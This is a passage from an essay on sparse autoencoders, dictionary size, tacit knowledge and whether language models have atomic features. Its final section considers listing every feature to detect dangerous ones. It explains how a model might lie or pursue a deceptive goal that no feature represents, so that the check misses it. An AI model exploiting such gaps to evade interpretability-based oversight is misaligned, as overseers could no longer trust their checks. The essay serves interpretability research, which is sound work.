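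Architecture is harder to rule out, because most of these comparisons involve only transformers. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) compares Pythia-70M with Mamba, which uses a running memory instead of attention, and reports that Mamba groups features differently. But Pythia's SAE had 32,768 latents and Mamba's had 12,288, and dictionary size alone can change how features are grouped.

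A stronger test would use models trained on different text, train their SAEs on different text too, and compare the latents on a third set of text. It could also vary which features occur together. For example, blue things might usually be square in one SAE's training text and round in the other's. If SAEs mainly learn common combinations, the first should learn "blue square" and the second "blue circle". If both instead learned separate latents for "blue", "square" and "circle", shared statistics would be a much less likely explanation for the match.

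## Is there one correct level of detail for describing a model?

Even if every SAE trained on every language model learned the same latent for dogs, we could still ask whether "dog" is the right size for a unit, since the models also deal with greyhounds and with animals in general.

In 2024 a researcher who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind wrote an essay arguing against the "strong feature hypothesis", which combines two claims. The first, the strong linear representation hypothesis, is that all of a model's computation works on features stored as directions. The second is that each direction stands for something a person can understand on its own, such as Arabic text or the Golden Gate Bridge. If both were true, a long enough list of features would describe the model completely. The researcher accepted that many features are linear and wasn't sure how many people fully held the strong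 view, but thought many research plans relied on it.

### Is "dog" a simple concept?

"Dog" might be a compound of all the breeds, or "greyhound" might be a compound of "dog" and something else. According to the essay, the world probably doesn't divide into simple concepts in one natural way. If it doesn't, researchers can always make a catalogue of features finer, until it has one entry for each data point and explains nothing.

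The essay compares this to a story by Jorge Luis Borges about Funes, a man with a perfect memory who gives every number its own name. Ordinary numerals can express any number below a million with ten digits, using up to six at a time. Funes needs a million names but uses only one at a time. An SAE with a large enough dictionary, trained with a strong enough penalty on active latents, would learn a system like Funes's. But only digits let someone add two numbers column by column. If a network added this way, describing it with Funes's names would hide its method.

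The theory of Peng and colleagues partly answers this question. It defines an atom as an entry in the most economical dictionary, whether or not the concept seems simple, so "dog" and "greyhound" can both be atoms. Their uniqueness theorem also rules out the extreme catalogue, with one entry per example, as an exact description, provided that the model has atoms and their strengths vary freely. On a finite set of training examples, however, that catalogue is still exact.

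### Units with no meaning in the text

A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, a real variable that may not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. A transformer could have similar variables, which carry intermediate results from one layer to another. A latent for a counter would look like noise to researchers who label latents from the texts that activate them. The essay argues that it would be surprising if transformers had no such variables, but it does not show that they have any.

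A latent's role can also differ from what the texts that activate it most strongly suggest. The researcher studied how small Pythia models match verbs to nouns across a relative clause, as in "the keys that the man holds are". The models seemed to use several latents to track whether the noun was singular or plural, but those latents' top texts suggested something narrower.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes two principles for deciding what an internal state represents. The first is based on information, meaning what the state correlates with in the world, and the second on use, meaning what further processing and behaviour the state produces. Labelling a latent from its examples relies on information, and steering relies on use. Chalmers notes that information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts, and that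 use often doesn't settle what the state represents, so many theories now combine the two.

Anthropic's researchers found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the model flattered the user. Chalmers points out that someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so this latent might reflect a tendency in the model's behaviour rather than a concept the model uses.

If a unit's meaning depends on its use, a dictionary of directions and labels leaves out part of that meaning. This is less of a problem for the claim that features are atomic than for the dictionary, because a direction could be a single unit and still have several uses.

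### What a chess program knows

The essay's other main argument is that a model can know something without having a feature for it. It draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representations. An explicit representation is stored and used by a system, like an entry in a table, while a tacit one is built into the way the system works. *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) explains the distinction with a pocket calculator. A calculator that looked up "2 + 2" in a table would represent the answer explicitly. An ordinary calculator stores neither such a table nor the rules of arithmetic, but engineers designed its circuits to follow those rules. The two calculators could give identical answers, so their behaviour alone would not show which kind of representation they used.

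The essay applies this to chess. A program might look up a stored rule about how knights move, or it might have circuits that together produce only legal moves. AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through future positions, is a clearer example. Suppose it prefers move A to move B because a search 200 moves deep found better results after A. The program must store its decision somewhere, but it may not store any reason for it. The researcher would be surprised to find such a literal search in a language model's weights. The example shows only that a system can play well for reasons that none of its parts represent.

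A regress argument suggests that some knowledge has to be tacit. Suppose a model recognises Arabic by activating an Arabic feature. We then have to explain what makes that feature activate on Arabic text. If the answer is another feature that already encodes how to recognise Arabic, the same question arises for that feature. The explanation has to end with machinery that activates a feature without using a further representation.

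In a later review, the researcher said that the essay should have been written more confidently, and called this argument fatal to any version of the hypothesis in which features explain a model's understanding. The researcher found a purely "atomic" version more defensible, but was still sceptical of it. In that version, atoms are the main format in which the model stores information, but they need not mean anything to a person.

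The calculator shows why the regress is less of a problem for the idea of atoms. It stores no rules of arithmetic, but it stores the numbers it is adding, some interim results and the answer, and an engineer could list all of these exactly. A language model could likewise have a definite list of atoms, with the knowledge of how to use them built into its weights. The list would be correct but would leave out much of the knowledge built into the model.

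Tacit knowledge also makes it harder to tell which features a model has. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) gives an example from image models. The layer just before the one with a dog-head detector has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A linear probe can combine these to predict accurately whether the picture contains a dog's head, even though the model may not yet have a feature for one. Finding a "dog head" direction with a probe therefore doesn't show that the model treats a dog head as a unit at that layer.

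### Would any economical vocabulary use the same words?

The best argument for privileged units is that they make descriptions more economical. Peng and colleagues compare a dictionary of features to a language whose speakers must describe every situation in a few words. If a speaker had only the word "sidewalktree" for a tree beside a sidewalk, they would have to call a tree on its own a "nosidewalk sidewalktree". Peng and colleagues conclude that when situations vary, an economical vocabulary tends to have separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk". They call this pressure a "rigidity principle".

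They suggest this pressure helps explain why nearly all human languages share concepts such as "knee", "sky" and "to drink", which linguists collect in Swadesh lists. If people and AI models both use sparse representations, it might also explain why people can understand so many latents.

How strong the pressure is depends on how often things occur separately. Suppose that a share $p$ of scenes contain both a tree and a sidewalk, and the rest contain only a tree. The average number of words per scene is

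$$2p + (1-p) = 1 + p$$

with the ordinary words, and

$$p + 2(1-p) = 2 - p$$

with the invented ones. The invented vocabulary is shorter on average whenever $p$ is more than a half. At $p = 0.9$ it needs 1.1 words per scene instead of 1.9. It runs into trouble only when someone has to describe a sidewalk without a tree, which takes a third word, "notree". Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem excludes such cases by assuming that every combination of atoms occurs. It also counts the longest description instead of the average, and the longest takes two words in both vocabularies.

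The evidence from human languages is limited. Swadesh lists usually contain only one or two hundred concepts, which linguists chose because nearly every language has words for them. The lists don't show how much of a whole vocabulary languages share. People everywhere also have knees, see the sky and need to drink, so they would probably have words for these things even if economy played no part.

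The argument applies better to SAEs than to the language models they describe. An SAE has a limited dictionary and must use few latents at a time. A language model is trained to predict text, not to describe each activation in as few units as possible. Superposition gives the model some reason to be sparse, but doesn't require the shortest description or the smallest vocabulary. The argument therefore explains why SAEs would tend to find atoms if a model had them, but gives less reason to think that the model has them.

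### Are features the parts of meaning?

Philosophers were arguing about basic units of meaning long before SAEs existed. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) asks whether SAE features refute holism, the view that an expression's meaning depends at least partly on its relations to other expressions. Language models seem to fit this view because they place words with similar meanings near one another. Models with different numbers of dimensions can also give a word the same neighbours. SAEs suggest an alternative, in which "king" gets its meaning from the features that make it up, such as "royal" and "masculine".

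Grindrod argues that rebuilding an activation from parts does not show that those are parts of its meaning. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be identical, and we could rebuild many words from a shared stock of them. But we would learn nothing from the columns about what the words mean.

Real latents also look unlike basic meanings. Grindrod examined the word "growing" in a sentence near the start of *Moby-Dick* and found four latents with a noticeable effect in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model. One responded to forms of "grow" and was at 45% of its maximum activation. The other three, at 8 to 15%, responded to "-ing" endings, words that tend to come before "me" or "myself", and verbs involving the body. The first latent supplies most of the meaning, so we learn little more from the decomposition than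 that "growing" means "grow". Grindrod chose this example because it was unusually clean. A random sample of latents from Gemma 2 2B included one for roofing materials, one for video compression standards, and one for aviation regulations and pilot credentials.

This is good evidence that SAEs don't break words down into a short list of basic concepts, but atoms in Peng and colleagues' sense can be as specific as a genus of plants. Grindrod notes that SAE features may fit atomism, the view that each unit has its meaning independently of the others, better than they fit the idea that words are made of simpler meanings. The paper columns are also compatible with atoms, because a unit can be real without having a meaning. Printed words, for example, are made of letters, most of which mean nothing on their own.

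Grindrod also discusses an objection by the philosopher Jerry Fodor to breaking meanings into parts. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, we should be able to remove "coloured" and keep the rest. But the rest must still pick out red, which is already a colour, so "coloured" seems redundant. A similar problem arises in SAEs for parent and child features such as "coloured" and "red", where the data don't fully determine the child's direction. We can still subtract one vector from the other, but the result may not correspond to anything the model represents on its own.

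Atoms and holism may be compatible. Suppose a model represents "king" as "royal" plus "masculine", "queen" as "royal" plus "feminine", and "girl" as "young" plus "feminine", using perpendicular directions of equal length. The cosine similarity is then 0.5 between "king" and "queen", 0.5 between "queen" and "girl", and 0 between "king" and "girl". The atoms produce a network of similar and dissimilar words, and a holist could say that this network gives the words their meanings. Grindrod accepts that a parts-based view of meaning can be consistent with holism. So the closeness of similar words is not evidence against atoms.

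Grindrod proposes treating features as points in the network, alongside words. This requires separate, countable features, but there is always a third direction between any two. Grindrod replies that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning, or between Helen Keller and Jane Goodall. That is plausible for these pairs but less so for temperatures or ages, and Grindrod allows that some meanings, such as the meaning of "tall", may be continuous. This kind of holism also requires a definite list of features, but they don't have to be indivisible.

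### Choosing a dictionary for the task

Leask and colleagues suggest trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task. For example, making a model forget Einstein but not other physicists may require a large dictionary with a latent for him, while a small one may work better for detecting any text about science. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rule for choosing the size in advance.

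Chalmers defends a similar pluralism about explanations. An account of a system's algorithm may predict its behaviour best, while an account of its goals and beliefs may be easier to understand and give reasons for what it does. Olah also expects researchers to work at several levels, but wants the lowest level to provide a foundation. Programmers rarely think about machine instructions, but can use them to check a claim about a program. If there are no privileged units, researchers have no such check when two dictionaries lead to different explanations of the same output, and would have to test the explanations by intervening on the model.

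A useful latent doesn't need to be atomic when researchers can check the result directly. If a latent detects spam accurately on new messages, it doesn't matter whether it is a mixture. Researchers looking for one example of a worrying representation don't need it to be atomic either, as long as interventions confirm what it does.

It is less satisfactory for claims about situations nobody has tested. A latent composed of "blue" and "square" detects blue things well while most blue things are square, but fails when they are round. If researchers knew a latent was an atom, they would have some reason to expect it to keep working when the usual combinations changed. Without that knowledge, they need to test it again on each new kind of text.

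### Listing every feature and checking it

The most ambitious use of features would be to list all of them and check whether any are dangerous. The proposal dates from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of small networks. Olah explains that, for safety, researchers would like to know that a model will never lie or manipulate people, but machine learning normally measures average performance on a particular range of inputs. A complete set of features might provide "a hook to enumerate over" and so let researchers draw conclusions about all of the model's behaviour, though Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative.

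The list would have to be complete, because a single missing feature could make a claim about "never" false. Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents. According to Chalmers, just under half of them seemed interpretable, and just over half of London's 32 boroughs seemed to have their own latent. Anthropic's researchers speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more features to find. The essay on the strong feature hypothesis questions this inference, because a model might know a fact without having a separate feature for it. A missing latent for a borough could therefore mean that the dictionary is too small, that the model combines other features, or that its knowledge is tacit. Researchers would need to know which before calling the list complete.

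The list would also have to be stable. If another training run produced different latents, the first list could be missing a dangerous feature that appears in the second. Even a stable list could mislead if its latents were not atomic, because a latent with a harmless label could contain a harmful component. Feature absorption could also make a general latent for deception miss some cases.

Checking features one at a time would not be enough to tell what a model is representing. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also matters whether the model has something as a goal or only believes that it has happened. With 34 million latents, there are about 578 trillion possible pairs, and the concepts in each pair could be related in different ways. Olah hopes that features will form families,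 such as one feature for each combination of a word and a language, so that researchers can understand many of them together. That would make the list of features easier to check, but it would not by itself show how the model combines them on a given input.

Finally, a dangerous tendency might not have a feature at all. The essay notes that many animals behave as if they were trying to maximise their reproductive success, although this apparent goal emerges from many separate behaviours and nothing inside them represents it. A language model could pursue a goal in the same way, and then even a complete and stable list of its atoms would not include that goal. Olah suggests that researchers may need to rule out only "deliberate" failures, though it is unclear how to define them. A list would be more useful for this narrower purpose if deliberate deception required the model to represent explicitly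 that it was deceiving someone.
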